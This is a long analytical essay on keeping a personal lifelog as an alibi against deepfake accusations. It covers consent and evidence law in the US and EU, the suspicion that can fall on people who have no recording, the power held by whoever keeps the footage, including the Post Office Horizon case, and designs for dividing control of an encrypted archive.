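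Whether most people would gain from a lifelog depends on how often each danger arises. Suppose, for illustration, that over ten years a person has a 1 in 200 chance of facing a serious accusation based on a deepfake, and that the lifelog defeats half of these accusations. It then rescues 1 person in 400. Suppose also that 1 in 20 people face a lawsuit or investigation in which the other side obtains the archive, and that the archive harms a tenth of them. That is 1 person in 200, so harm is twice as common as rescue. On these numbers, the lifelog is still worthwhile if a rescue matters more than twice as much as a typical harm. Avoiding prison for murder would easily matter that much, but avoiding a week of embarrassment might not.

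A politician with many enemies has more reason than most people to fear a deepfake, while someone in a bitter divorce may have more reason to fear having to hand over their recordings in legal discovery. Weighing only these risks to the keeper leaves out the harm to other people in the footage, who may have broken no law and never agreed to appear in it.

Chesney and Citron raise a harder objection in *Deep Fakes*, which is that investigators with lawful access to a life log would "stumble across" unrelated misconduct by the customer or others. A person innocent of taking a bribe may still have driven after drinking, paid a builder in cash to avoid tax or lied on an insurance form. Police can often use evidence of another crime that they find while properly carrying out a warrant.

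Data handed over in one investigation can be used in another, as happened to Burch. He let police download his phone during a hit-and-run investigation, apparently expecting them to look at his text messages. The police kept the download, and two months later detectives from another agency searched it for evidence of VanderHeyden's murder. They found that he had viewed news stories about her death dozens of times. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the evidence, concluding that even if the search was defective, the officers had done nothing that justified excluding it.

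Most people would be glad that the police caught a murderer this way, but the approach would be much less attractive if detectives searched an innocent person's alibi footage for minor offences. Chesney and Citron also warn that investigators could use embarrassing material as leverage even if it revealed no crime. In a system where nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas, a defendant with a good alibi might accept a deal to keep an affair, a medical condition or a friend's immigration status out of court.

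Chesney and Citron nevertheless allow that widespread life logging could do more good than harm if laws controlled access to the data. Such a law could let a person offer an alibi without exposing the rest of the archive to unrelated investigations. *Chatrie* does not provide that protection. It requires police to justify a search, but it does not require them to disregard what they see once they have a valid warrant.

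The councillor can reduce the exposure without a new law by encrypting the archive with a key that only the councillor holds, so that the company has nothing readable to give to police or to leak. Google made a related change when it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices. According to NC Criminal Law, Justice Samuel Alito pointed out in his dissent in *Chatrie* that a warrant to Google for those records would now find nothing.

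Encryption is less useful in the custody dispute. The judge can order the councillor to produce readable footage and penalise a refusal. Even a valid Fifth Amendment objection can hurt the councillor's case, because American civil courts may draw an unfavourable inference from a party's silence. Losing the key would also make the whole archive unreadable, including the alibi.

The other method is to erase recordings after a short time. Routine deletion before any dispute is foreseeable is usually lawful, and nobody can search footage that no longer exists. But a company may have to stop deleting because of a lawsuit that has nothing to do with its customers. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence for their copyright claims. OpenAI had to keep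 saving new conversations until September.

Short retention also weakens the protection the archive provides. If the councillor erases footage after 30 days and the bribery video appears on day 60, Tuesday's hash will still be in the public log, but the kitchen footage to compare with it will be gone.

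## What does constant recording cost everyone else?

The councillor's camera also films the husband, the child, the friend who comes to dinner and the constituent who stops in the street to talk about a debt. Someone who speaks to twenty people a day will record about 7,300 conversations a year and may never need any of them as evidence. The other people in those conversations lose some privacy to protect the person recording, often without agreeing to it. If enough people record themselves, anyone who doesn't could come under suspicion for having no recording to show.

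### Consent in the United States

American law restricts recording sound far more than recording pictures. The Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* explains that, under federal law, using a device to capture other people's conversations without a court's approval can lead to five years in prison, unless one of the people talking has agreed. Someone wearing a recording pendant can give that consent in conversations they take part in. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions*, this exemption does not protect anyone who records in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

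Most states have a similar rule, known as one-party consent. An old guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press counts 38 states, plus Washington, DC, that let people secretly record conversations they take part in. But a device that is always on can also record conversations its owner takes no part in. If the councillor leaves a pendant running on the kitchen table and goes upstairs, nobody in the conversation it picks up has agreed to the recording.

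About a dozen states require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. In Florida, secretly recording one is a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, and the state's courts cannot use the recording as evidence. The Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2015) describes *McDade v. State*, in which a 16-year-old girl secretly recorded conversations confirming that her stepfather had sexually abused her. The trial court admitted the recordings and he was convicted, but in 2014 the Florida Supreme Court ruled them inadmissible. The legislature then made an exception for children who reasonably expect to record evidence of sexual or physical violence against them. The exception would not help a councillor who secretly recorded a developer to refute a fake version of their conversation.

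Laws that require all parties to consent to a recording can protect an attacker instead of the victim. In 1996 Kathleen Weinstein, a New Jersey teacher, secretly taped the teenager who abducted and later killed her, and the tape helped police find him. New Jersey requires only one party's consent, but in an all-party state at that time, her recording could have been illegal and inadmissible.

Whether a court will admit an unlawful recording can depend on the kind of case. California's statute, reproduced in Justia's *CA Penal Code § 632* (2024), bars secret recordings of confidential conversations from almost all proceedings and allows fines of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both for making them. But the state's Supreme Court held in *People v. Guzman* (2019) that this ban no longer applies to evidence in criminal trials. Federal courts follow federal law, so the Ninth Circuit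 in *U.S. v. Zemek* (1980) treated one party's consent as enough even where state law requires everyone's. A Californian councillor who secretly recorded the developer could therefore probably play the recording in a criminal trial but not in a custody case, and might be jailed for making it.

Telling people about the recording avoids most of these problems. Oregon generally requires notice before anyone records an in-person conversation, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that law in *Project Veritas v. Schmidt* (2025) after a group that does undercover journalism challenged it. The judges called it a "relatively modest notice requirement", according to the ABA Journal's *Oregon law barring secret audio recordings does not violate First Amendment*. A reporter recording one interview can easily give notice, but a lifelogger would have to do so perhaps twenty times a day, and some people would say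 less or walk away. News From The States reports that the law does not cover the visual part of a recording, so an Oregonian could film all day without notice if the camera recorded no sound.

Legal protection may also shrink as recording spreads. California's statute does not cover conversations in which people can reasonably expect that someone may overhear or record them. If pendants became as common as phones, courts might apply that exception more often, and people without one would lose protection too.

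Recent disputes over AI recorders have also centred on notice and consent. In August 2025 Justin Brewer, a Californian with no Otter account, sued the company, alleging that its AI notetaker had recorded a video call without his consent. Such claims matter to pendant wearers because a company that uses a conversation for its own purposes might count as an eavesdropper even if the wearer took part. By October 2025 a hobbyist was charging $60 to disable the warning light on Meta's Ray-Ban camera glasses. In February 2026 a Los Angeles judge threatened to hold in contempt anyone who had used AI glasses to record in her courtroom.

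### Consent in Europe

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers pictures and sound that show or identify a person. It exempts "purely personal or household" activity, but a lifelog may not qualify. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice narrowly interpreted the same exemption in an earlier law. František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner, had fixed a camera under his roof after attackers repeatedly broke his windows. It filmed his entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. After another attack, the footage helped police identify two suspects, one of whom challenged the filming.

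The Court held that a camera covering even part of a public space falls outside the exemption. Ryneš's filming could still be lawful, because the authorities could take into account his interest in protecting his family and property. A European lifelogger wears a camera in public every day, so would probably need a similar justification. The councillor has a better claim to the exemption at home, but might lose it by publishing the footage. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court had already refused to apply the exemption to a website that anyone could read.

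In a more recent case, Stockholm's public transport company gave its ticket inspectors body cameras to document assaults and keep staff safe, according to Euro Security's *European Court of Justice establishes clear rules for body cameras*. The cameras overwrote their footage after a minute unless an inspector saved it, as A&O Shearman's *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information* (2026) explains. Sweden's privacy authority nevertheless fined the company 16 million kronor for several breaches, including giving passengers too little information.

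On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a body camera collects data directly from the people it films, so they must receive certain information immediately. This includes who is recording, why, on what legal basis and how long they will keep the footage. A warning sign can give the most important points if the rest is easy to find. The Court left a Swedish court to decide the dispute over a fine.

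The ruling depends on how the camera collects data, so a lifelogger outside the household exemption would probably have the same duty, but would find it hard to fulfil. An inspector deals with passengers one at a time, and the company can put up signs, but a person walking down a shopping street films hundreds of strangers who could hardly read a badge on a coat.

People in the footage can also ask for its erasure. If the councillor's dinner guest succeeded, the archive would have a gap on an evening the councillor might later need to account for. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed for legal claims, but it is doubtful that this covers an accusation nobody has yet made. Footage that breaches data protection law can still be usable in court, as the German dashcam ruling showed.

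### When having no recording looks suspicious

Consent law protects people from other people's cameras, but not from pressure to buy their own. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, explains how voluntary disclosure can become hard to refuse. In his example, a buyer wants a sealed crate of oranges. The buyer knows that the crate holds at most 100, can count them after delivery and can penalise a seller who lies.

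A seller with 100 oranges will say so to get the full price. The buyer then knows that any silent seller has at most 99, so a seller with 99 does better to speak as well. The same reasoning applies to the seller with 98, then 97, and so on down to the seller with one orange, who has nothing to gain by speaking. Disclosure is voluntary, but the buyer assumes the worst about any seller who stays silent.

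As more accused people produce convincing recordings as alibis, those without one look more likely to be guilty. Suppose videos accuse 1,000 people, half of them falsely, and the guilty have no alibi to show. If a tenth of the innocent can produce a recording, that clears 50 people and leaves 450 innocent and 500 guilty, so someone without a recording is 53 percent likely to be guilty. If nine-tenths of the innocent can produce one, only 50 innocent people remain alongside the 500 guilty, and the figure rises to 91 percent, even though those 50 have not changed their behaviour.

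This pressure arises only if disclosure is easy and the audience can check it. Peppet quotes Judge Richard Posner's warning that the process can fail if "the signal is easily faked". An ordinary home video is now easy to fake, so not having one should count for little. Signed footage and outside timestamps would make the councillor's alibi more credible, but they would also increase the pressure on everyone else, because lacking an alibi would become more damaging.

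The audience also has to know that the silent person has something to disclose. Every orange seller has a crate, but most accused people today have no archive and can't easily prove it. "I don't record myself" is believable while lifelogs are rare, but it becomes less believable as more people record, even when it is true.

Shoppers sometimes fail to assume the worst about a product with no label. Before US law required nutrition labels on salad dressing, low-fat brands consistently used them and fattier ones did not. Shoppers therefore could not tell the fattiest dressings from the moderately fatty ones. An accused person who has no recording benefits less from this kind of uncertainty, because people know from the accusation what the recording might have shown.

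Some of the best evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from car insurance, where some insurers offer discounts to drivers who let a device monitor them. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied one large American programme and found that safer drivers were more likely to join, as the theory predicts. But many drivers were reluctant, the insurer had to offer large discounts, and the unmonitored group did not unravel. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021), customers would on average have given up $93 to avoid monitoring.

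This is only partly reassuring. The data covered 2012 to 2016, and the drivers were deciding whether to accept short-term tracking for a discount. A lifelog is far more intrusive, which should put more people off, but fear of losing a job or going to prison is a stronger incentive than a cheaper premium. Dashcams are a closer comparison. Some British insurers have offered discounts for them, but drivers without one do not seem to have come under suspicion.

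People can also refuse because they value privacy for its own sake, which Lin distinguishes from wanting to hide something unfavourable. The more people refuse on principle, the less anyone can infer from a refusal. But a person who sells monitoring may encourage the view that refusal is suspicious. Peppet quotes an executive whose company was installing iris scanners in León, Mexico: "Opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

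A law that forbids employers to ask for lifelogs would probably not be enough, because applicants with flattering footage could volunteer it. Peppet also discusses rules against using information. Applied to alibis, such a rule could forbid employers to hold a missing recording against anyone. American criminal law already has a limited rule of this kind. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court barred prosecutors from asking jurors to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as evidence of guilt. That rule might not stop prosecutors from pointing out that the defendant has no footage.

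### The right to leave things behind

Allen (2008) warns in *Dredging Up the Past* that lifelogs could encourage emotional blackmail, exploitation and government control. She also worries that they could make it harder for people to move on from their mistakes. Suppose a woman slaps a friend at a party and a dozen bystanders record it. She can delete her own copy, and the friend can forgive her, but the bystanders' recordings remain.

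Defenders of lifelogging reply that a single clip is more misleading than a full record, which would also show the argument beforehand, the apology and years of friendship. They say people learn from a mistake by seeing it in context rather than forgetting it. They also doubt that lifeloggers add much to the photographs and security footage that already show anyone who goes out.

The reply works best if people watch the whole record. Jennifer Ringley ran a webcam in her home from 1996 to 2003 to show what a young woman's life was really like, but strangers circulated the sexual images without the rest. The comparison with security cameras is also weaker for a camera worn in other people's kitchens and bedrooms.

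Allen recommends that nobody should have to keep a lifelog, and that people who do should own it and be free to delete anything. The freedom to delete conflicts with defensive self-recording. If an archive reveals every deletion, an owner who erases an incident leaves a gap that someone may later hold against them. Jacquemard, Novitzky and colleagues, in *Challenges and Opportunities of Lifelog Technologies*, reviewed 52 works and found that several also raised concerns about social pressure to keep a log, because people might take its absence as a sign of something to hide.

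### Recording from below

Supporters of widespread recording argue that powerful institutions already watch everyone else, so giving up personal cameras would only protect the powerful. Steve Mann, a Toronto professor, has documented his life with a wearable camera since 1978, according to Communications of the ACM. He helped popularise the word "sousveillance", from the French "sous" (below), for ordinary people recording those in authority to hold them to account.

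In 2012 Mann said that staff at a McDonald's in Paris had tried to pull his camera glasses off his head. The glasses did not normally keep their images, but he said the damage had preserved pictures of the people involved, which he published. McDonald's denied that there had been a physical altercation, and without the pictures Mann would have had only his own account as evidence.

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the writer David Brin imagined two cities full of cameras. Only the police can see the pictures in one city, while every citizen can see them in the other, which also has cameras inside police headquarters. Brin thought cameras would spread regardless of the law, so the important question was who could look through them.

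Such recording by bystanders has since contradicted police accounts of killings and helped convict the officers. In April 2015 Michael Slager, a police officer in South Carolina, said he had shot Walter Scott because Scott had taken his Taser and he feared for his life. Feidin Santana's phone video showed Slager firing at Scott's back as he ran away. Slager later pleaded guilty to a federal civil rights offence and received a 20-year sentence. In May 2020 Minneapolis police announced that George Floyd had died after a "medical incident". Darnella Frazier, who was 17, had filmed Officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury convicted Chauvin of murder.

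Both families were lucky that someone with a phone was there. A person whom the police stop on an empty road at night has no such witness, but a worn camera could record the stop. Universal recording would also help with the councillor's hardest problem, which is that people may not trust an archive its owner controls. If the dinner guest kept a lifelog too, there would be a second recording of Tuesday evening, and a forger would have to defeat both. Spies and stalkers would also keep appearing in other people's footage.

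Critics answer that equal access to recordings does not create equal power. The security expert Bruce Schneier gave the example of a police officer who demands someone's identification. Seeing the officer's identification in return does not make the two equal, because only the officer can make an arrest. Video does not guarantee a prosecution either. In 2014 Ramsey Orta filmed a New York officer with his arm around Eric Garner's neck as Garner said he could not breathe. Garner died, and a grand jury declined to indict the officer.

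The bystander cases also support a narrower practice than lifelogging. Santana and Frazier began filming because they saw police using force in public, and neither needed a record of their private life. Oregon's law requires notice before recording most private conversations, but makes exceptions for recording police on duty and felonies that endanger life. Even Brin's second city bans cameras from many indoor places.

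A lifelog also records the people around the wearer. The councillor's camera may occasionally catch an abusive officer, but on most days it will film a cleaner, a waiter or a constituent asking for help with rent. The councillor's defence puts these people under surveillance by someone who often has more power than they do, and they may not feel able to object.

### Who could keep a credible archive?

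Many people can afford a $50 pendant, but it doesn't produce an archive that could survive a serious challenge. Sixteen hours of video a day at the quality in the councillor's scheme adds up to about 10.6 terabytes a year. If storage costs $5 per terabyte a month, keeping one year's footage costs about $640 a year, and two years' footage costs twice as much. The owner also needs a camera that signs its video and, in a dispute, perhaps a lawyer and a forensic expert.

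Many others cannot record continuously because of their jobs. Therapists, nurses and lawyers have to protect other people's secrets, and prisons, courts and secure offices often ban cameras. Someone who spends eight hours a day in such a place has no record of half their waking life. They may need a record of those hours, since an accuser can easily make a fake recording set in their workplace, as happened to the Maryland principal Eric Eiswert.

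Constant recording can be more dangerous at home than at work. A person living with a violent partner might want to record the abuse, but the partner could find the camera or demand to see the footage. Peppet asks how suspicious someone would look if they refused a spouse's request to share their locations through their phones. A controlling spouse could demand access to a lifelog in the same way, and it would reveal far more than location. In a refuge, one resident's camera could reveal where all the others were hiding.

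For people at risk from the state, keeping the archive at all may be the greater danger. *Lifelogging under fascism* warns that authorities can sometimes buy data from companies without going to court. An immigrant without legal status who recorded every evening to guard against a fake could also record the homes and workplaces of friends in the same position.

Some people would also refuse because they don't expect fair treatment. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 applicants to colleges that made SAT scores optional. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold scores even when the scores were reasonably good, perhaps because they considered the test biased. An admissions officer who assumed every missing score was bad would have misjudged these applicants.

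The same mistake could harm a nurse whose hospital bans cameras. If 90 percent of innocent people could produce an alibi recording, a viewer who ignored the ban would think she was 91 percent likely to be guilty. The ban would fully explain her missing footage, but only to people who knew about it and were willing to consider it.

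## Who gains power when proof depends on an archive?

Custodians, the people or organisations that physically hold archives, become more powerful as people stop trusting video on its own. If a councillor leaves the kitchen footage with a storage company, the footage becomes easier to believe because the councillor can no longer quietly edit it, but the company can now decide whether anyone sees it.

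Cheng (2026), in *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence*, explains this change in terms of base rates, people's rough sense of how often a kind of evidence is forged. People accept banknotes with little thought because counterfeits are rare, but they question witnesses because lying is easy. Technology can change these expectations. A printed letterhead was harder to forge than a handwritten note until cheap colour printing reversed that. If anyone can fake a video, Cheng argues, trust in it "can derive only from the evidence's attributed source".

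American courts long required a witness to say that a photograph was accurate, and the photograph then served only to illustrate the testimony. Security cameras made this impractical because they often recorded events that nobody had seen, so courts began to accept images if someone proved that the recording process was reliable. Cheng thinks deepfakes could push courts back towards relying on a witness who vouches for the picture.

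The witness who vouches for a lifelog could be the wearer, who has an obvious motive to lie, or somebody from the company that stored the recording. The Las Vegas police defeated Demissie's deepfake claim partly by having their own systems administrator vouch for their files. Few private people have a systems administrator, so they would have to rely on the storage company's.

Cheng accepts that cryptographic markers in phones could preserve some trust in images themselves. The markers would make the storage company less important, but the camera's maker would still decide which signatures remain valid, as Nikon did when it revoked its certificates.

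Daniel Capra, in the papers of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, calls Cheng's argument nihilistic. He expects deepfakes to fool jurors for a long time before their expectations adjust. He also objects that a general level of trust in video would apply equally to real and fake videos. He is right that jurors would still need a way to tell them apart, and a custodian's word is one of the few available.

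Cheng worries instead that people from mistrusted groups will struggle to prove anything if proof depends on trust. Recordings have sometimes helped them, for example by letting a bystander with a phone contradict a police officer without having the officer's standing. If viewers judge a recording by who supplied it, the bystander loses much of that advantage, and viewers will favour a lifelogger who can afford a respected custodian.

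### When the custodian is a party

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020), the philosopher Regina Rini argues that recordings keep testimony honest in two ways. They correct false statements, as when a Japanese finance official denied sexually harassing a reporter in 2018 and she released her audio. They also discourage people from lying, because anyone describing a public event knows somebody may have recorded it. Rini considers this second effect more important. She fears that deepfakes will reduce recordings to another form of testimony, "only as reliable as the reputation of their creator".

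Her most famous example is Richard Nixon, who controlled the White House tapes that incriminated him. He refused to hand over recordings and published edited transcripts instead. One tape had a gap of eighteen and a half minutes, which a panel of experts attributed to at least five erasures. He gave up the recording that ended his presidency only after the Supreme Court ordered him to in 1974.

The tape was convincing partly because it harmed Nixon, who had kept it. He had no reason to fabricate a recording of himself ordering the CIA to obstruct an investigation. A tape that cleared him would have deserved more suspicion, and today he would also have to show that nobody had generated it with AI. A recording can therefore remain persuasive evidence against the person who keeps it, but only if somebody can force its release.

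A custodian can also threaten people with a recording that may not exist. After firing the FBI director James Comey in 2017, President Trump warned that Comey had "better hope" there were no tapes of their conversations. About a month later Trump said he had none, and Rini notes that many observers took this as support for Comey. Someone making the same threat today could generate a fake tape.

The fear of being recorded also deters people only if they expect the recording to reach someone who will act on it. Derek Chauvin knelt on other people's necks in front of body cameras in 2017, three years before he murdered George Floyd. In one case he pressed his knee into a handcuffed woman's neck for nearly five minutes, and in another he knelt on a 14-year-old boy for 15 minutes. According to ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, supervisors had access to both recordings and cleared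 him. The city released the recordings in 2023, after a judge ordered it to.

### How police control their footage

American politicians promised that body cameras would make the police more accountable, but generally left police departments in charge of the recordings. ProPublica examined 101 deaths at the hands of police in June 2022, involving 131 agencies in 34 states. It confirmed that body-camera footage existed for 79 of the deaths, but more than a year later the authorities or the victims' families had released footage of only 33.

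Some agencies refuse outright to release footage. South Carolina was the first state to require body cameras, but under the same law the footage is not a public record. In 2021 sheriff's deputies there fired nearly 50 times at a young man sitting in his truck. The sheriff refused to release the video and said the man had pointed a shotgun at the deputies. The man survived, sued and obtained the footage, which did not show him pointing a shotgun at them.

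In 2020, New York's police department promised to publish footage of serious incidents within 30 days. By December 2023 there had been 380 such incidents, and ProPublica found that the department had met its deadline twice. The department said that it also had to respect the law and people's privacy. Privacy is a good reason to withhold some footage, but the department decided for itself whether its reasons were good enough, and anyone who disagreed had to go to court.

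A custodian can also mislead people by choosing what to show. In September 2017 New York officers shot and killed Miguel Richards, who was standing in his bedroom with a small folding knife, after his landlord had asked them to check on him. It was the first killing by the city's police recorded by a body camera. A week later the department published a compilation from four officers' cameras "for clear viewing of the event as a totality". The video stopped when the officers fired, and it left out recordings from other units that had responded. Ruth Lowenkron, a disability rights lawyer, asked for the rest. The department refused, then sent her redacted footage, and she and her colleagues sued.

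Selective release can distort the public's view of disputed incidents. Suppose a department has recordings of 100 such incidents, half of which favour the officers. If it releases nine in ten of the favourable recordings and two in ten of the others, the public sees 55 recordings, of which 45, or 82 percent, favour the officers. Every one is genuine, so checking hashes and signatures would not reveal the bias. Viewers who knew the release rates could work out that a withheld recording was 89 percent likely to be unfavourable, but outsiders rarely know them.

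The custodian can also use footage before anyone else sees it. New York's 2017 policy let officers facing a complaint watch the recording before they made a statement. An officer who wanted to lie could then use the video to prepare a false statement that it didn't contradict.

### Companies that hold private recordings

A company storing lifelogs would not usually have such a direct interest in each dispute, but Chesney and Citron warned in *Deep Fakes* about the "position of power" suppliers would hold. They expected a supplier to be tempted to use the data for marketing or sell access to parts of it, even after promising to earn money only from subscriptions. They called such a collection a "database of ruin", a phrase borrowed from the law professor Paul Ohm.

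Companies that hold less complete records have already given customers reason to worry. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, had given employees and contractors far too much access to customers' videos, and that one employee had watched thousands of recordings from cameras in women's bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million. Early in 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported that contractors in Kenya had reviewed intimate footage from Meta's camera glasses while labelling data for its AI.

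Outsiders can also break into an archive. In March 2021, hackers used an administrator's account at Verkada, a security-camera company, to access about 150,000 cameras, including some in hospitals, schools and a jail. A forger with similar access to a lifelogging company could collect material for a convincing fake and learn when the victim's camera was off.

In January 2025 the FTC accused General Motors of collecting data on how customers drove and selling it without their proper consent. The data included hard braking and late-night driving, and it reached insurers through companies that compile consumer reports. The cars had supplied evidence against drivers whom nobody had accused of anything.

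Customers cannot rely on the terms they signed up to either. In April 2025 Meta told owners of its Ray-Ban glasses that they could no longer opt out of having their voice recordings stored, although they could still delete them. The company may also be sold. Amazon agreed to buy Bee, the maker of a wearable recorder, in July 2025. Meta bought Limitless that December, stopped selling its pendant and promised existing customers at least one more year of support.

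Customers of Humane, which made a wearable AI pin with a camera, fared worse. When HP agreed to buy much of the business in February 2025, Humane gave customers ten days' notice that their pins would stop working and that it would delete their remaining data. If the councillor had stored the recording of Tuesday evening with such a company and missed the email, the alibi would have disappeared before the bribery video came out, even though no one meant to destroy evidence.

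Meta's purchase of Limitless also puts a lifelog vendor and a social media platform under one owner. Chesney and Citron expected a successful lifelog vendor to depend on agreements with platforms. A platform that owns the vendor needs no agreement, and it might take a fake down within minutes. But it would both hold the councillor's evidence and decide whether the public saw the accusation. A councillor campaigning to regulate Meta might reasonably want someone else to handle at least one of these.

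An employer that keeps the archive could have a conflict of interest. *Deep Fakes* points out that an employer could require staff to wear recorders for their own protection and use the same recordings to catch misconduct. An employee who says her manager threatened her would then need a recording that their employer holds. A court could order the employer to produce it, but she would have to sue, or at least demand that the employer preserve it, before it was routinely erased. Meanwhile, the employer could search months of her conversations.

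### The Post Office and Horizon

The British Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a court trusts an institution's records and the institution controls the evidence that they are wrong. Sub-postmasters, who are mostly self-employed, run local branches. In 1999 the Post Office began giving them Horizon, an accounting system from the company now called Fujitsu. Faults in the software made money seem to be missing, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters responsible. Some used their savings to cover shortfalls that did not exist.

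The Post Office also brought private prosecutions against them. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports that the Post Office secured more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Dillon's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* puts the number of cases at over 900, including those brought by other prosecutors.

A change in the law had made these prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. This could be a nuisance, and one shoplifting case reached the House of Lords over whether a store detective could vouch for the shop's till rolls. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to Law Gazette.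 The section's repeal took effect in 2000.

Courts then presumed under common law that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The Post Office had argued for the change when the Law Commission consulted on it. Solicitors Journal notes that the Post Office could then prosecute without having to prove that Horizon was reliable.

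In principle, a sub-postmaster could rebut the presumption with evidence of a fault. But the Post Office and Fujitsu held the error reports and the detailed audit records. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, went on trial in 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers blamed Horizon and asked for more information about it. A report on a fault in the system reached the Post Office's legal department days before the trial, but her lawyers never received it. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

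The Post Office also insisted for years that nobody could alter a branch's accounts remotely. In December 2019, in a case brought by 555 claimants, the High Court found that Fujitsu staff could do so without the sub-postmaster knowing, and that the early version of Horizon was far from robust. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's, and Parliament overturned most of the rest by statute in May 2024. The public inquiry reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

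Reform of the presumption has been slow. The government asked for evidence in January 2025, and the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* acknowledged that the wrongful convictions had exposed the rule's limits. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a member of the House of Lords later proposed an amendment, and the minister Lord Stockwood said work was under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion". No replacement seems to have become law in England and Wales by December 2026.

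People disagree about how much the presumption was to blame. According to BCS, the British professional body for computing, the ministry attributed the injustice to "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence" and doubted that a different presumption would prevent them. Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society, said that the presumption had contributed. Both explanations are probably right, and each problem made the other worse. Because the defendant had to prove a fault, the Post Office could win by keeping quiet about faults. Silence would have helped it much less if it had first had to show that Horizon worked.

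A lifelogging company could cause a smaller version of the same injustice. Suppose the councillor's camera records all of Tuesday evening, but a server fault loses the upload from 6:50 to 7:20. The company's log lists the camera as off for that half hour. In the worked example, a gap at the disputed time raised a viewer's belief in the councillor's guilt from 80 to 96 percent. The councillor would need the company's fault reports to explain the lost half hour, and a court that presumed the log correct would expect the councillor to find them.

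Unlike the Post Office, which prosecuted Misra, the company would not be prosecuting the councillor. But its business would depend on a reputation for complete records, so it would have as good a reason to hide faults as to prevent them.

The ministry is also considering whether to treat ordinary digital material, such as text messages, differently from evidence that software generates. In a lifelog, the footage resembles ordinary digital material, but software generates the timestamps, the transcripts and the record of when the camera was on. Requiring proof of reliability only for the software-generated evidence would help the councillor challenge the false gap, but it would also make a genuine alibi more expensive to prove.

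### Dividing control of the archive

Several designs would limit any one custodian's power. The simplest is for the councillor to encrypt the archive and keep the only key, so that the storage company cannot read it. But the company could still delete the files or close the account, so the councillor would need a second copy elsewhere. The councillor must also trust whoever writes the encryption software, because an update could secretly send the key to someone else.

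The councillor might lose the key, and anyone who can coerce the councillor can open everything. Governments can also pressure the company that offers the encryption. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering new British customers its strongest protection for cloud data, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access.

The councillor could instead divide the key so that nobody can use it alone. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. The councillor, a sister and a lawyer each receive one other point on the line. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Any two points fix the line and therefore the key. With a curve instead of a line, the councillor could require all three points.

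Suppose each person has a 5 percent chance of losing their share and a 5 percent chance of giving it up under pressure, independently of the others.

| Who must agree | Chance that the archive becomes unreadable | Chance that someone can force it open |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 5% | 5% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 14.3% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three reduces both dangers. Requiring all three makes the archive very hard to force open but easy to lose, and any one person can block its release. The figures are optimistic because the three risks are not independent. One court could order all three people to cooperate, and in a divorce the sister and the lawyer might both refuse to help. The device that combines the shares also briefly holds the whole key. A separate key for each day would limit the damage, because the key to one day's recordings would not open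 any others.

Another safeguard is a public log of every access, showing who opened the archive, when, and which segments they saw. The councillor could then discover that an employee had been browsing. The Ring case suggests such a log would be useful, since the FTC alleged that the company had monitored its staff so poorly that it could not tell how many had looked at customers' videos.

The log is useful only if nobody can open the archive without creating an entry. A company that keeps its own readable copy can look at that instead. The keyholders could refuse to release their shares until an entry appears in the log, but two of them could still agree to skip that step. If the log's operator loses its signing key, the old entries survive, but the log cannot accept new ones until it has a new key. An operator under pressure could show the councillor a false version, so several outsiders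 should keep copies and compare them. A published entry showing that a prosecutor had opened Tuesday evening's recording would reveal the investigation, so the log would have to disguise names or delay some entries.

An independent escrow service could give the councillor a neutral witness, which none of this does. It would hold recordings for people on all sides and release them under published rules, much as a court reporter has a duty of accuracy to both parties. The councillor would have to trust its staff, its finances and its independence from whoever pays it. A service that got most of its income from police departments or large employers might be slow to release recordings that embarrassed them. It should also have to report its faults to both sides in a dispute, a duty that could have saved many sub-postmasters from wrongful conviction.

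Escrow also concentrates risk. If one service holds everyone's footage and keys, the loss of a single key could leave thousands of people without the footage they need to prove an alibi, and a coerced administrator could expose thousands of families. It would be safer for one organisation to store the encrypted footage and another to hold the keys, because an attacker would then have to defeat both. The two would need separate owners, and the purchases of Bee and Limitless show how quickly ownership can change.

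Short retention would limit how much footage any custodian could search, sell or leak. A councillor who lost the key would lose only the last few weeks of footage, and a coerced keyholder could reveal no more than that. However, the councillor has to trust the company to delete the footage. In 2023 the FTC and the Justice Department accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa recordings for years and failing to honour parents' requests to delete them. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. If each day's footage were encrypted with a separate key, the councillor could make any leftover copies unreadable by destroying the old keys, unless someone had saved them.

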